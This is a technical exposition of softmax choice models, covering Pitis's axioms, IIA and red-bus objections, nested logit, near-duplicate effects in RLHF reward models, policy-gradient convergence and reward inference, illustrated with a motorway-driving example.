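In this account $1/\beta$ sets how heavily precision is penalised. If the penalty is very large, the driver falls back on her default, which need not be uniform. Suppose her habit is to stay behind 60% of the time, overtake 30% and stop 10%. With the same values and $\beta = 1$, she now overtakes 57% of the time, compared with 72% under a uniform default. An analyst who assumed a uniform default would infer that overtaking is worth only 0.31 more to her than staying behind, when the true gap is 1. Habit and preference both add to the log-odds, and we can separate them only by watching her in situations where the rewards differ but the habit stays the same.

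The result also depends on the logarithm. If the penalty for precision is instead the sum of the squared probabilities, the driver's best policy is to overtake 75% of the time, stay behind 25% and never stop. Pitis compares a family of entropy measures that includes this quadratic one, and finds that only Shannon entropy, the logarithmic measure behind softmax, satisfies IIA.

Matějka and McKay put the cost at an earlier stage. Their chooser does not know what the options are worth and decides how much to find out. The cost is $\lambda$ times the expected fall in the entropy of her beliefs, which is roughly proportional to the number of yes-or-no questions she has to ask. They assume nothing about which questions she asks, only that she asks the most useful ones for the money. If the options turn out to be worth $v_1, \dots, v_N$, she chooses option $i$ with probability

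$$P_i(v) = \frac{P_i^0\, e^{v_i/\lambda}}{\sum_j P_j^0\, e^{v_j/\lambda}},$$

where $P_i^0$ is how often she chooses option $i$ on average, across all the situations she thinks possible. Ortega and Braun take the default as given, whereas here the weights $P_i^0$ are part of the solution. They are all equal when the options look interchangeable before she investigates, and the rule is then an ordinary softmax with $\beta = 1/\lambda$.

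This condition suits a tourist choosing among unfamiliar restaurants better than it suits an expert. An experienced driver knows before she looks at the traffic that stopping in the lane is almost never a good idea. When such prior knowledge matters, the chooser may do something an ordinary softmax does not allow and ignore some options altogether, even if they might be the best.

Adding an option can even make an existing one more likely to be chosen. In Matějka and McKay's example, option 1 pays 0 in a likely state of the world and 1 in an unlikely one, while option 2 always pays 1/2. If the first state is likely enough, the expert takes option 2 without investigating. Now add option 3, which pays a large amount in the likely state and loses as much in the unlikely one. Finding out which state holds is now worthwhile, and when it turns out to be the unlikely one, she sometimes takes option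 1. No random utility model can produce this pattern, so the information-cost and noise accounts agree only in special cases.

### What it is worth to have a choice

None of these arguments settles whether the scores should be $Q^*$ or soft action values. Pitis addresses this with axioms that lead to the softmax policy, an entropy bonus in the agent's objective, and a recursion for soft action values.

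Pitis applies the independence axiom of expected utility theory only to chance events in the environment, not to the agent's own choices. The axiom makes a lottery worth exactly the average of its outcomes. Applied to an agent's random choices, it would seem to require that a choice be worth the average of its options, with no bonus for entropy. Suppose a passenger draws lots to decide whether the driver overtakes, using the same odds as the driver's own random choice. The outcomes have the same probabilities either way, but the driver could have done otherwise only if she decides for herself, and Pitis allows that ability to have value.

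The axiom Policy IIA and the requirement that better actions be more probable together give the softmax, by the Cauchy argument above. Another axiom, *Value IIA*, links the policy to the value of a menu (the set of actions on offer). It requires the probability of choosing an action to depend only on how much value the menu would lose if we removed that action. The function from lost value to probability must be the same for every menu, whatever its size.

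Pitis's proof builds a menu of three actions by adding them in different orders. The total value must come out the same each time. If $f(p)$ is the value lost by removing an action of probability $p$, this condition and the one for two actions leave only $f(p) = -\frac{1}{\beta}\log(1-p)$. The value of a state is then

$$V(s) = \frac{1}{\beta}\log\sum_a e^{\beta Q(s,a)} = \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\,Q(s,a) + \frac{1}{\beta}H(\pi),$$

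where $H$ is the entropy of the policy in that state. Together with $Q(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V(s')]$, this is the *soft Bellman equation*, the recursion behind soft action values.

For the driver with $\beta = 1$, the average reward of 2.68 and the entropy of 0.64 make the menu worth 3.33. Removing overtaking would lower that value by 1.28, removing staying behind by 0.31, and removing stopping by 0.013. The formula $1 - e^{-\text{loss}}$ converts these losses back into her choice probabilities of 72%, 27% and 1.3%.

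The argument depends heavily on Value IIA, as Pitis acknowledges. Policy IIA alone yields a softmax over whatever values we supply, and Value IIA is needed to show that these should be soft action values. The Boltzmann-rational policy, which uses $Q^*$, violates Value IIA. Under $Q^*$ a menu is worth as much as its best action, so removing either staying behind or stopping would not lower the value of the driver's menu, yet she stays behind twenty times as often as she stops. These axioms therefore cannot justify a softmax over $Q^*$.

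Pitis shows that, given the other axioms, we can replace Value IIA with *marginal consistency*, under which a small increase in an action's value raises the value of the menu by that increase times the action's probability. This condition sounds more natural but has the same consequences, some of them odd. For example, a driver whose only options are two identical ways of overtaking would be better off by $\ln 2 / \beta$ than a driver whose only option is one of them. Pitis assumes that choice is valuable and does not explain why. He also uses the axioms to say how an artificial agent ought to choose, and describes the result as a justification of softmax "as a design choice", whereas Luce was trying to describe people. The theorem shows what follows from the axioms, but it is not evidence that drivers satisfy them.

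No axiom determines $\beta$ either. The theorem guarantees only that some positive $\beta$ exists, and its size means nothing until we set the scale of the rewards. But Pitis shows that, for a given reward, raising $\beta$ never lowers the return that the soft-Bellman agent actually earns. This supports using $\beta$ to compare the competence of two experts who have the same reward.

### What an analyst commits to

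Anyone who uses an ordinary softmax to describe an expert makes at least four claims about her behaviour:

- **Costly mistakes are rarer than cheap ones.** The rate is also fixed. With $\beta = 2.2$, every further unit of lost value divides an action's odds against the best action by 9, whether it is the first unit or the tenth. An expert who avoids all disasters equally well, but is careless about small losses, does not fit.
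- **Every available action has a positive probability.** One terrible action hardly matters, but many of them can. Suppose there is one good action and 10,000 bad ones, each worth 4 less. With $\beta = 2.2$ each bad action is almost 7,000 times less likely than the good one, and yet together they take 60% of the probability.
- **Errors are independent across occasions.** Once we know the state, a mistake yesterday tells us nothing about today. A driver who consistently overestimates the speed of oncoming cars will make the same mistake in the same conditions every time, and the model will read her error as a preference.
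- **The odds between two actions ignore the rest of the menu.** This is IIA, and it requires us to know what the expert regards as a separate action.

The derivations differ in which of these claims they support. A random utility model with normal errors also gives every action a positive probability, but the odds between two actions change with what other actions are available. In Matějka and McKay's model, the chooser can give some options zero probability.

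Several lines of argument lead to the softmax formula, which Pitis regards as evidence of its importance. Their agreement is weaker evidence about how people choose, because the arguments share an assumption that may be false. Luce's ratio condition, independent errors and a uniform default all treat the options as equally unrelated.

A chooser can also violate IIA because it is unsure what the options are worth. Pitis gives an example with Thompson sampling, a method in which an agent draws a possible value for each action from its beliefs and takes the highest. Suppose the agent believes action $a$ is worth 2 or 5 with equal probability, and $b$ is worth 0 or 4 with equal probability. Between these two, it picks $a$ in three of the four equally likely combinations. If a third action $c$ is certainly worth 3, the agent picks $c$ only when it draws 2 for $a$ and 0 for $b$, a case in which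 it would otherwise have picked $a$. Adding $c$ therefore lowers the odds of $a$ over $b$ from 3:1 to 2:1.

### Red buses and blue buses

The best-known objection to IIA comes from the economist Gerard Debreu, who reviewed Luce's book in 1960. In Matějka and McKay's version, a commuter is indifferent between a bus and a train and takes each half the time. The bus company then introduces a second bus that differs only in colour, which the commuter does not care about. Under IIA, the odds between the train and the original bus stay even, and the two buses are equally attractive, so each of the three options gets 1/3. We would expect the train to keep its half and the buses to share the other half.

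The problem is the assumption that the errors are independent. On a day when the commuter feels like taking the bus, she feels like taking either bus, so the errors for the two buses should be almost identical. Changing only the error distribution would not help, because when three options have equal values and independent errors from the same distribution, each is chosen a third of the time by symmetry.

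McFadden shows that the problem affects every model that gives each option a single score and ignores similarity. In his example, people choose between a pony and two bicycles that differ only in colour. They choose the pony half the time whether one bicycle or both are on offer, and when both are, they choose each bicycle a quarter of the time. They choose the pony twice as often as the first bicycle in the three-way choice, so the pony should have the higher score. People should then choose the pony over the second bicycle more often than they choose the first bicycle over the second, but they do both half the time, so no set of scores can produce this pattern.

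Under a softmax model, the preferences inferred from an expert's choices depend on how the modeller lists the actions. The driver overtakes nine times in ten, which gives a gap between overtaking and staying behind of $\ln 9 = 2.2$ (with $\beta = 1$). Suppose the modeller records overtaking at 110 km/h and at 112 km/h as separate actions, and the driver uses each equally often. Each now has a probability of 45%, and the inferred gap falls to $\ln 4.5 = 1.5$. With ten equally used speeds, each has a probability of 9% against 10% for staying behind, so the driver appears to slightly prefer staying behind, although her behaviour has not changed.

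Pitis describes the same effect in a language model that chooses among eleven equally good responses. Ten are paraphrases of one answer, and the eleventh says something different. A softmax gives the paraphrases together about 91% of the probability and the distinct response about 9%. If the paraphrases count as one answer, each of the two answers should get about half. Sequences of actions raise the same problem, since many routes to a destination differ only in trivial details. Psychologists have found violations of IIA in laboratory experiments.

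Matějka and McKay's model avoids Debreu's objection because the chooser knows in advance which options share a payoff, and treats exact duplicates as one option. Matějka and McKay also work through intermediate cases, in which each bus is equally likely to be fast (worth 1) or slow (worth 0) and the train is always worth 1/2. If the two buses are always equally fast, the chooser takes a bus half the time. If exactly one bus is fast each time, the chooser concentrates on finding out which one it is and never takes the train.

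IIA still has practical advantages where it holds. Pitis notes that a designer can add or remove actions without recalibrating the odds between the others. McFadden's *Modeling the Choice of Residential Location* (1978) proves that an analyst can estimate the weights consistently from a random sample of the options, as long as the sample includes the one the person chose, so a study of home buyers does not need data on every dwelling in the city.

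### Nested logit

The usual repair, which McFadden develops in the same paper, is to group similar options into nests. The chooser first picks a nest and then an option within it. For a train with value $V_1$ and two buses with values $V_2$ and $V_3$, the probability of taking the train is

$$P(\text{train}) = \frac{e^{V_1}}{e^{V_1} + \left(e^{V_2/(1-\sigma)} + e^{V_3/(1-\sigma)}\right)^{1-\sigma}}.$$

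The parameter $\sigma$ measures how similar the buses are in ways the analyst has not recorded. At $\sigma = 0$ the formula reduces to the ordinary softmax. As $\sigma$ approaches 1, the nest counts as a single option with the value of its best member. Within the nest, the chooser follows a softmax with inverse temperature $1/(1-\sigma)$, so a small advantage affects the choice between near-identical buses more than the choice between a bus and a train.

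When all the options have the same value, a nest of $n$ options has a weight of $n^{1-\sigma}$ against 1 for an option on its own. With two buses and $\sigma = 0.5$, the nest weighs $2^{0.5} = 1.41$, and the train gets $1/2.41$, or 41%. The same calculation applies to Pitis's ten paraphrases:

| σ | Train, against two buses | Distinct response, against ten paraphrases |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33.3% | 9.1% |
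| 0.5 | 41.4% | 24.0% |
| 0.9 | 48.3% | 44.3% |
| approaching 1 | 50% | 50% |

The analyst can estimate $\sigma$ from choices and use the estimate to test IIA, since a value well above 0 means that the ordinary softmax is wrong. McFadden shows that the model remains consistent with random utility as long as $1-\sigma$ lies between 0 and 1. The chooser then still maximises a noisy value, but the errors within a nest are correlated.

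The analyst must still decide which options belong together. This is easy for buses but harder for a driver's manoeuvres, where overtaking late resembles overtaking early in one respect and staying behind in another. IIA also still holds within each nest, so the problem returns if a nest contains near-duplicates, unless the analyst subdivides it again.

### Near-duplicates in reward models

Duplicates matter in practice for reward models, which developers fit to people's choices with a softmax and use to score a language model's responses. *RLHF and IIA* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2023) shows that near-duplicate responses can make a reward model give higher scores to responses that most people dislike.

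A basic example has three responses. The first two mean much the same thing, and 60% of people prefer either of them to the third, while the other 40% prefer the third. The 60% pick between the first two at random, so the choices among all three split 30%, 30% and 40%. A softmax fitted to these choices gives the third response the highest reward, by $\ln(4/3) = 0.29$. If people instead compare one of the first two responses with the third, the split is 60% to 40%, and the fitted reward is higher for the response that most people prefer.

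In simulations with the same 60–40 division of opinion, Xu and colleagues trained policies on sets of responses drawn from a model that already produced the popular kind 80% of the time. Policies trained on pairs consistently gave popular responses, while those trained on larger sets consistently gave unpopular ones.

The good starting model made the problem worse because it filled the sets with popular responses that split the vote. According to the formula in their proof, training on enough data goes wrong with sets of four from this starting model whenever the majority is smaller than about 66%. With sets of three, the threshold is 60%.

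They also tested a trained reward model on a single question, whether Oppenheimer won a Nobel Prize. GPT-3.5 wrote concise answers and GPT-4 wrote more informative ones. GPT-4 also stood in for the annotators, and was told to favour informative answers 70% of the time and concise ones 30%. The reward model was built on a small version of Google's PaLM 2, and each condition used 800 queries. When each query contained one answer of each kind, the model picked the preferred answer in about 70% of test cases. When each contained one concise answer and three informative ones, its accuracy fell below 50%, worse than guessing.

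The softmax formula predicts this result. The informative answers share 70% of the choices and get about 23% each, so the concise answer looks better at 30%. The experiment used simulated annotators and one prompt, though Xu and colleagues report similar results with other prompts. The experiment shows that the mechanism works in a trained neural network, but it does not measure how often real preference data contain enough near-duplicates to cause trouble.

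Xu and colleagues suggest that splitting each large query into several pairwise comparisons might be more robust. Whether it is depends on what the annotators report. If they name only their favourite of the four answers, the concise answer wins three comparisons in 30% of queries and loses one in the other 70%. It therefore averages 0.9 wins and 0.7 losses per query, and the fitted reward has the same error as before. If they rank all four answers, the concise one still averages 0.9 wins per query but loses 2.1 comparisons, and the fitted reward puts the answers in the right order.

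*Inclusive learning*, which uses the logarithm of the model's own probability of a response as the reward, fails even with pairwise queries. Suppose there are 10 popular responses and 100 unpopular ones, and each popular response is preferred to each unpopular one 60% of the time. To match this split, the model must make each popular response 1.5 times as probable as each unpopular one. The popular responses together then get only 13% of the total probability. Xu and colleagues expect this to favour long answers, since there are more ways to word them.

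*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) reports a simulation with disagreeing annotators in which an RLHF policy chose the majority's favourite, B, almost every time when the only alternative was R. When a third option, G, was added, the policy chose R almost every time. This violates independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA) as voting theory defines it, which concerns a group's ranking rather than one person's odds of choosing one option over another.

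*The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a result that explains such reversals. Fitting a two-option softmax to the comparisons ranks the options by their Borda count, which adds up how often each one beats the others. Suppose that 60% of people rank B first, R second and G third, while 40% rank R first, G second and B third. B beats R by 60 to 40. But R beats G every time and B beats G only 60% of the time, so R has the higher Borda count, 1.4 to 1.2. Each person's choices are consistent, and the reversal comes entirely from fitting one set of scores to two groups with different rankings.

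More pairwise comparisons from the same people would not reveal the two groups. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a proof that identifying different types of annotator requires rankings of at least three responses.

Other researchers have tried to keep duplicate responses from changing the fitted rewards. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (2025) proposes that adding a copy of an existing response should leave the entire learned reward function unchanged. This is stricter than the usual condition in voting theory, which requires only that the winner stay the same. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* describes work by Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), who reweight the comparisons so that the learned ranking respects unanimous and majority preferences, and analyse how it responds to clones. Pitis recommends nested logit here too, with similar responses in the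 same nest, but in July 2026 he knew of nobody who had developed it for RLHF.

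## Softmax policies in actor-critic learning

The derivations so far assume a chooser who already has values. A program that learns by trial and error starts without them and adjusts its choices using the rewards it receives. Actor-critic algorithms do this with two sets of weights. The *actor* is the policy that selects actions, often a linear softmax. The *critic* estimates how much reward to expect, and the algorithm uses these estimates to judge whether an action turned out well or badly.

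### One update on the motorway

Suppose a program is learning to drive on the three-lane motorway. It uses the same features as before and currently has weights of 1 on time saved and −1 on risk, so it overtakes 66.5% of the time. Its critic estimates $V(s)$, the expected total of discounted reward from state $s$ onwards if the program keeps its current policy. After each action, the algorithm computes the *temporal-difference error*:

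$$\delta = r + \gamma V(s') - V(s).$$

Suppose the critic estimates the value of the position behind the lorry as 4. The program overtakes, receives a reward of 0.9 and reaches a state with the same estimated value. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the error is 0.9 + 3.6 − 4 = +0.5, so overtaking went better than expected.

The simplest algorithm that Bhatnagar, Sutton and colleagues (2007), in *Natural-Gradient Actor-Critic Algorithms*, analyse uses this error twice. The critic moves its estimate for the state towards the better outcome, and the actor changes its weights by

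$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\, \delta\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi(a \mid s),$$

which is the step size times the error times the log-probability gradient. For overtaking, that gradient is (0.76, 0.33). With a step size of 0.1, the weights move by (0.038, 0.017), to (1.038, −0.983). An error of −0.5 would have moved them equally far in the opposite direction:

| | Overtake | Stay | Move right |
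|---|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 0.665 | 0.245 | 0.090 |
| After an error of +0.5 | 0.688 | 0.231 | 0.082 |
| After an error of −0.5 | 0.642 | 0.259 | 0.099 |

Behavioural cloning uses the same gradient but gives every recorded action a weight of +1, because it treats whatever the expert did as worth copying. The actor-critic update uses the error as the weight instead, so an action that turns out badly becomes less likely.

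The critic's estimates go out of date whenever the policy changes. Bhatnagar and colleagues therefore shrink the actor's step size faster than the critic's, so that the policy changes slowly enough for the critic's estimates to track it.

### The policy gradient theorem

The update is useful only if it tends to increase the program's total reward. Let $J(\theta)$ be the expected total of discounted reward from the starting state, and let $Q^\pi(s,a)$ be the expected total from taking action $a$ and then following the current policy, not the optimal one as in $Q^*$. The *policy gradient theorem*, which Sutton and colleagues prove, is

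$$\nabla_\theta J = \sum_s d^\pi(s) \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\, Q^\pi(s,a)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi(a \mid s),$$

where $d^\pi(s)$ is how often the policy visits state $s$, with later visits discounted.

The formula does not include the derivative of $d^\pi$, even though a change in the weights also changes which states the program reaches. The proof starts from the value of a state, $V^\pi(s) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\, Q^\pi(s,a)$. Its derivative has one part for the change in the action probabilities and another for the change in $Q^\pi$. The immediate reward and the transition probabilities do not depend on $\theta$, so $Q^\pi$ changes only through the value of the next state. Repeating this step for each later state leaves a sum of the effects of changing the action probabilities in each state the program visits. A program can estimate this sum from its own driving, without a model of the traffic.

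Because the log-probability gradients average to zero under the policy, we can subtract from $Q^\pi$ any number that depends only on the state without changing the policy gradient. Subtracting $V^\pi(s)$ gives the *advantage*, which measures how much better an action is than the policy's average in that state. Bhatnagar and colleagues show that if the critic's values are correct, the expected temporal-difference error after an action equals its advantage, so an actor that uses this error in its updates moves along the gradient of $J$ on average.

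REINFORCE, an older algorithm, needs no critic because it uses the reward collected over the rest of the episode. If a typical drive earns a total of 50, without a baseline every action, good or bad, gets a push about a hundred times as large as the one in the example. These pushes cancel on average, but they add a lot of noise. Sutton and colleagues remark that REINFORCE learns much more slowly than methods with a learned value function.

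### Critics with compatible features

A critic with few features will usually misestimate the values of some states. Bhatnagar and colleagues derive the bias that these errors in $V$ add to the actor's gradient. Sutton and colleagues avoid this bias with a critic of a particular form that estimates the values of actions instead of states.

Their critic is linear, and its features are the log-probability gradients of the policy. For a linear softmax actor this means

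$$f_w(s,a) = w \cdot \Big(x(s,a) - \sum_b \pi(b \mid s)\, x(s,b)\Big),$$

which uses the actor's own features with their average under the policy subtracted. Sutton and colleagues call such a critic *compatible* with the policy. Its weights $w$ must also minimise the squared error against $Q^\pi$, with each state and action counted as often as the policy visits it. At that minimum the derivative of the error is zero:

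$$\sum_s d^\pi(s) \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\,\big[Q^\pi(s,a) - f_w(s,a)\big]\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi(a \mid s) = 0.$$

The left-hand side is the difference between the policy gradient computed with the true values and the one computed with the critic. The two gradients are therefore equal, even if the critic is inaccurate.

Take the five following distances again, with distance as the only feature. Suppose they are worth 0, 1, 4, 3 and 2, and the program currently chooses among them uniformly. The best-fitting compatible critic has a weight of 0.6:

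| Distance | Value | True advantage | Critic's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | −2 | −1.2 |
| 2 | 1 | −1 | −0.6 |
| 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| 4 | 3 | 1 | 0.6 |
| 5 | 2 | 0 | 1.2 |

The critic's advantage estimates are wrong for every distance, and they rank 5 highest when 3 is best. But the policy gradient is 1.2 whether we compute it from the true advantages or from the estimates. With one feature, the policy can only shift probability towards longer or shorter distances, and the estimates give the exact benefit of that shift.

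The estimates of a compatible critic average to zero in every state, so the critic approximates the advantage. It can compare actions within a state but can't measure how good the state is. The result also depends on fitting the critic fully before each policy update. With that and suitable step sizes, Sutton and colleagues prove that the gradient goes to zero, so learning settles at a local optimum, which may be worse than the best policy the features allow.

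### The natural gradient

Plain gradient steps depend on the units of the features. If we measure time saved in seconds instead of minutes, the feature and the gradient for its weight both become 60 times larger. With the same step size, an update then changes the feature's contribution to the scores 3,600 times as much, even though the road is the same.

Kakade (2002), in *A Natural Policy Gradient*, measures the length of a step by how much it changes the action probabilities. This requires the *Fisher information matrix* $F$, the average of $\nabla \log \pi\, (\nabla \log \pi)^\top$ over the states and actions the policy visits. For a linear softmax, $F$ is the covariance matrix of the features under the policy, averaged over states. The *natural gradient* is $F^{-1}\nabla_\theta J$.

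The natural gradient is the compatible critic's weight vector. Substituting $f_w$ into the zero-derivative condition above gives $F w = \nabla_\theta J$, so $w = F^{-1}\nabla_\theta J$. The actor can therefore add a multiple of $w$ to its own weights. One of Bhatnagar and colleagues' algorithms does this, and so avoids estimating or inverting $F$.

Suppose that on the motorway overtaking is worth 3, staying 2 and moving right 0, with no later consequences. At the current weights the plain gradient is about (0.91, 0.34), which raises the weight on risk because overtaking is the best action and the only risky one. The natural gradient is (2, −3), which lowers that weight. A unit step along it changes the three actions' scores by 1, 0 and −2, and these changes differ from each other by the same amounts as the actions' values.

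Kakade proves a general version of this contrast for linear softmax policies. An extremely large natural gradient step leads to the action with the critic's highest value estimate in each state, while an equally large plain gradient step leads only to an action with an above-average estimate.

In a two-state example from Kakade, the natural gradient reaches the optimal policy about ten million times sooner than the plain gradient. Staying in one state gives a reward of 1 per step, and staying in the other gives 2. The program starts out spending 80% of its time in the lower-reward state. The plain gradient weights each state by how often the program visits it, so the program mostly learns to stay where it already is. Its share of time in the higher-reward state falls from 20% to about one in ten million before it recovers.

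Kakade also trained a linear softmax policy to play Tetris, using features such as column heights and the number of holes. The natural gradient did far better than the plain one. In a smaller version of the game, the plain gradient eventually caught up.

### When the best action has become improbable

Kakade's plateau comes from a state that the program rarely visits. A plateau can also come from an action it rarely takes, even in a problem with one state. Mei and Osband (2026), in *Delightful Gradients Accelerate Corner Escape*, explain this for a softmax in which each action has its own score. Under the plain gradient, an action's score changes at a rate equal to its probability times its advantage. The score of an excellent action therefore rises very slowly if the program takes that action only once in a thousand times.

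In one example, three actions give rewards of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1, and the program starts by choosing them with probabilities of 0.01, 0.05 and 0.94. The average reward is 0.149, so the two good actions have similar advantages, 0.85 and 0.75. But the program is five times as likely to choose the 0.9 action as the 1.0 action, so the 0.9 action's score rises more than four times as fast. The program soon leaves the worst action and settles on the second best.

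Once the program is there, the worst action helps keep it there. Suppose the probabilities are 0.01, 0.98 and 0.01. The average reward is 0.893, just below the second-best action's 0.9, because the program still takes the worst action 1% of the time. The second-best action therefore has a small positive advantage, 0.007, and since the program takes it nearly all the time, its score rises over six times as fast as the best action's. Close to this corner, the best action gains on the second best only if it is at least four times as probable as the worst. From the original starting point, the plain gradient needs more than 7,000 updates to escape. Mei, Xiao and colleagues (2020) had earlier named this sensitivity to the starting weights the "softmax gravity well" in *Escaping the Gravitational Pull of Softmax*.

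Delays compound when an early choice depends on later ones. *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2021) constructs a chain of states with at most three actions each. The program starts with a uniform policy and knows the gradient exactly, so neither a bad start nor noise causes the delays. The time to learn each key state is at least roughly the 1.5th power of the time needed two states earlier. Ignoring constants, if one state takes 1,000 updates, the states two, four and six places later take at least about 32,000, 5.6 million and 13 billion. The natural gradient avoids this growth because its number of updates increases only polynomially with the effective horizon, $1/(1-\gamma)$.

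Mei and Osband's remedy keeps the softmax but reweights each term in the gradient according to the action's advantage and how improbable it is, so rare bad actions have almost no influence. They prove that this method reaches the optimal policy in bandits (problems with a single state and no later consequences) and in larger problems with a separate score for every state and action. The proof does not extend to policies that share parameters across states, for which they construct a counterexample. In an image-classification test with a neural network, their method still recovered from bad starts faster than the plain gradient.

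### Which features let the gradient find the best action

When each action has its own score, the plain gradient eventually reaches the best action. Linear features remove that guarantee, because raising one action's score also affects others. Researchers long measured the risk by *approximation error*, the distance between the true rewards and the closest weighted sum of the features. Two papers posted in 2025 show that this is the wrong measure in bandits.

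Mei, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Ordering-based Conditions for Global Convergence of Policy Gradient Methods*, compare several sets of features for four actions that pay 9, 8, 7 and 6. The sets contain the same four feature vectors and differ only in which action has which vector:

| Features of the actions paying 9, 8, 7, 6 | Approximation error | Plain gradient | Natural gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
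| (0,−2), (−1,0), (0,1), (2,0) | 14.2 | Finds the best | Finds the best |
| (0,−2), (0,1), (−1,0), (2,0) | 14.3 | Stuck at 8 | Finds the best |
| (−1,0), (0,−2), (0,1), (2,0) | 14.6 | Finds the best | Stuck at 8 |

All three errors are nearly equal and far larger than the rewards' range of 3, yet each kind of gradient succeeds where the other fails. The gradients also differ in speed. In the first row, Mei and colleagues ran the natural gradient for 85 updates and the plain gradient for 8.5 million, with the same start and step size.

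They showed that the natural gradient finds the best action from every starting point if and only if that action has strictly the highest fitted reward, where the rewards are fitted by least squares with the available features. In the second row, the fitted rewards are 4, −2, −1 and 2. These are poor estimates of the true rewards, 9, 8, 7 and 6, but the best action still has the highest. In the third row, the fitted rewards are −0.6, 3.6, −1.8 and 1.2, so learning goes to the action with reward 8. If the best action ties for first place, the odds between the tied actions never change. When the condition holds, the shortfall in reward shrinks exponentially. The algorithm in this theorem weights all actions equally in the fit, whereas Kakade's version weights them by how often the policy takes them, and the two can differ when the fit is imperfect.

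The known conditions for the plain gradient depend on how all the actions are ranked. The condition in *Rethinking the Global Convergence of Softmax Policy Gradient with Linear Function Approximation* (Lin, Mei and colleagues, 2025) is that some weights $w$ give scores $w \cdot x(a)$ that put all the actions in the same order as their rewards. In the first row of the table, $w = (-1,-1)$ gives scores of 2, 1, −1 and −2, which is the right order. In the second row, no weights give the right order. Ranking the first action above the second requires a negative second weight, and ranking the third above the fourth requires a negative first weight, but when both weights are negative, the third action ranks above the second.

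A correct ranking is not enough by itself. Mei and colleagues' paper, which first appeared at a conference in 2023, stated that it was enough if, in addition, no action's feature vector was dominated by another's. Lin and colleagues report a counterexample to that theorem and replace the extra condition with one about the angles between feature differences. For all actions $i$, $j$ and $k$ such that $i$ pays more than both $j$ and $k$, and with $a^*$ as the best action, it requires

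$$\big(x(i) - x(j)\big) \cdot \big(x(a^*) - x(k)\big) \ge 0,$$

with strict inequality when $i = a^*$ or $j = k$. Roughly, any change of weights that favours a better action over a worse one must not set back the best action. With three actions, it is enough to check the case in which $i$ is the second best and $j$ and $k$ are both the worst. The motorway features pass this test when overtaking is best and moving right is worst, since (1, 0) · (3, 1) = 3.

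Lin and colleagues also show that learning can fail when the features represent the rewards perfectly. Three actions have rewards of 12, 8 and 4 and features (8, 0), (2, 5) and (2, 1), so weights of (1.5, 1) reproduce the rewards. But the product in the three-action test is (0, 4) · (6, −1) = −4, and it has to be positive. If the program has settled on the action with reward 8, its few remaining choices of the worst action push the second weight up. Each unit of increase lowers the worst action's score by 4 relative to the current favourite, but lowers the best action's score by 5. Only growth in the first weight could offset this, and that weight grows at a rate proportional to the best action's probability, which is shrinking towards zero. From some starting points, the program therefore never learns to choose the action with reward 12.

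Under the ranking and angle conditions, the plain gradient finds the best action from any starting point, even if the program receives only noisy rewards for the actions it samples. With a small enough step size, the expected shortfall after $T$ updates is proportional to $1/T$, but Lin and colleagues warn that the constant can be very large if the best action ever becomes very improbable. They also prove that the method eventually converges with any constant step size, though the reward may oscillate or stall first. The conditions are sufficient but not necessary, since the plain gradient also succeeded in the third row of the table, which violates the angle condition.

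These ranking results cover only bandits. In a problem with many states, the value of an action depends on the policy, so the ranking that the features must preserve can change during learning. Chen, Šiška and Szpruch (2026), in *Global linear convergence of entropy-regularized softmax policy gradient beyond tabular MDPs*, note that it is unclear how Lin and colleagues' conditions would apply there. They prove that the plain gradient converges exponentially fast with linear features and many states, but for an objective with an entropy bonus. They also assume that the features can represent the soft action values of every policy exactly, up to a constant for each state, so a correct ranking is not enough for their guarantee.

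### Why a trained agent still chooses at random

An analyst who fits a Boltzmann-rational policy to such an agent's behaviour might be wrong to interpret the scores as values or the randomness as a tendency to make mistakes.

Consider a program that chooses only between overtaking and staying behind, with a true difference in value of 1. It has a separate score for each action, starts at even odds and follows the exact gradient with a step size of 0.1. The number of updates it needs to reach a given probability of overtaking is roughly:

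| Probability of overtaking | Apparent β | Plain gradient | Natural gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2.2 | 66 | 22 |
| 99% | 4.6 | 540 | 46 |
| 99.9% | 6.9 | 5,060 | 69 |

The reward stays the same throughout, and only the amount of training changes. Under the natural gradient, the program is exactly Boltzmann-rational at every stage, with $\beta$ equal to the step size times the number of updates. The fitted $\beta$ therefore reflects how long the program has trained. This matters for anyone who fits actor-critic models to human choices or infers a learner's reward from its policy gradients.

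Limited features produce randomness that further training does not remove. With distance as its only feature, the program that chooses a following distance earns its highest average reward when each distance is about twice as likely as the next shorter one. It then chooses distance 5 about 52% of the time and distance 3, the best one, only 13%. Its average reward is 2.39, although always choosing distance 3 would earn 4. More training would not help, because no change to the program's single weight would raise the average. An analyst who mistook the program's scores for values would conclude that the longest distance is the best.

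In the setting that Chen and colleagues study, the scores do correspond to values. With an entropy bonus of strength $\tau$, the optimal policy is a softmax over soft action values with $\beta = 1/\tau$. Under their assumptions, the plain gradient converges to this policy, which stays random because the objective includes the entropy bonus.

Watching the agent for longer can help separate these cases, because randomness from unfinished learning should fade with training. But an agent on one of the plateaus described above can look settled for thousands of updates before its behaviour changes.

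## Inferring rewards from a softmax over action values

Inverse reinforcement learning methods differ in whether they apply the softmax to optimal action values, whole trajectories or soft action values. The choice can change the conclusion about what an expert wants.

### Scoring a proposed reward

The driver is behind another lorry, on a road with two chances to overtake. Overtaking now has a risk of 1 and costs no time. If she waits, she loses two minutes and reaches a straighter stretch. There she can overtake with a risk of 0.5, or follow the lorry into town and lose another eight minutes. The analyst assumes that her reward is a weighted sum of minutes lost and risk, with $\beta = 1$ and no discounting, and then works through five steps:

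1. Propose weights, say −0.2 per minute and −2 per unit of risk.
2. Solve for $Q^*$. Overtaking now is worth −2. After waiting, the better plan is to overtake on the straight, so waiting is worth −0.4 − 1 = −1.4.
3. Apply the softmax, which gives overtaking now a probability of 35%.
4. Score the record by adding up the log-probabilities of the actions she took.
5. Adjust the weights to raise the score, and go back to step 2.

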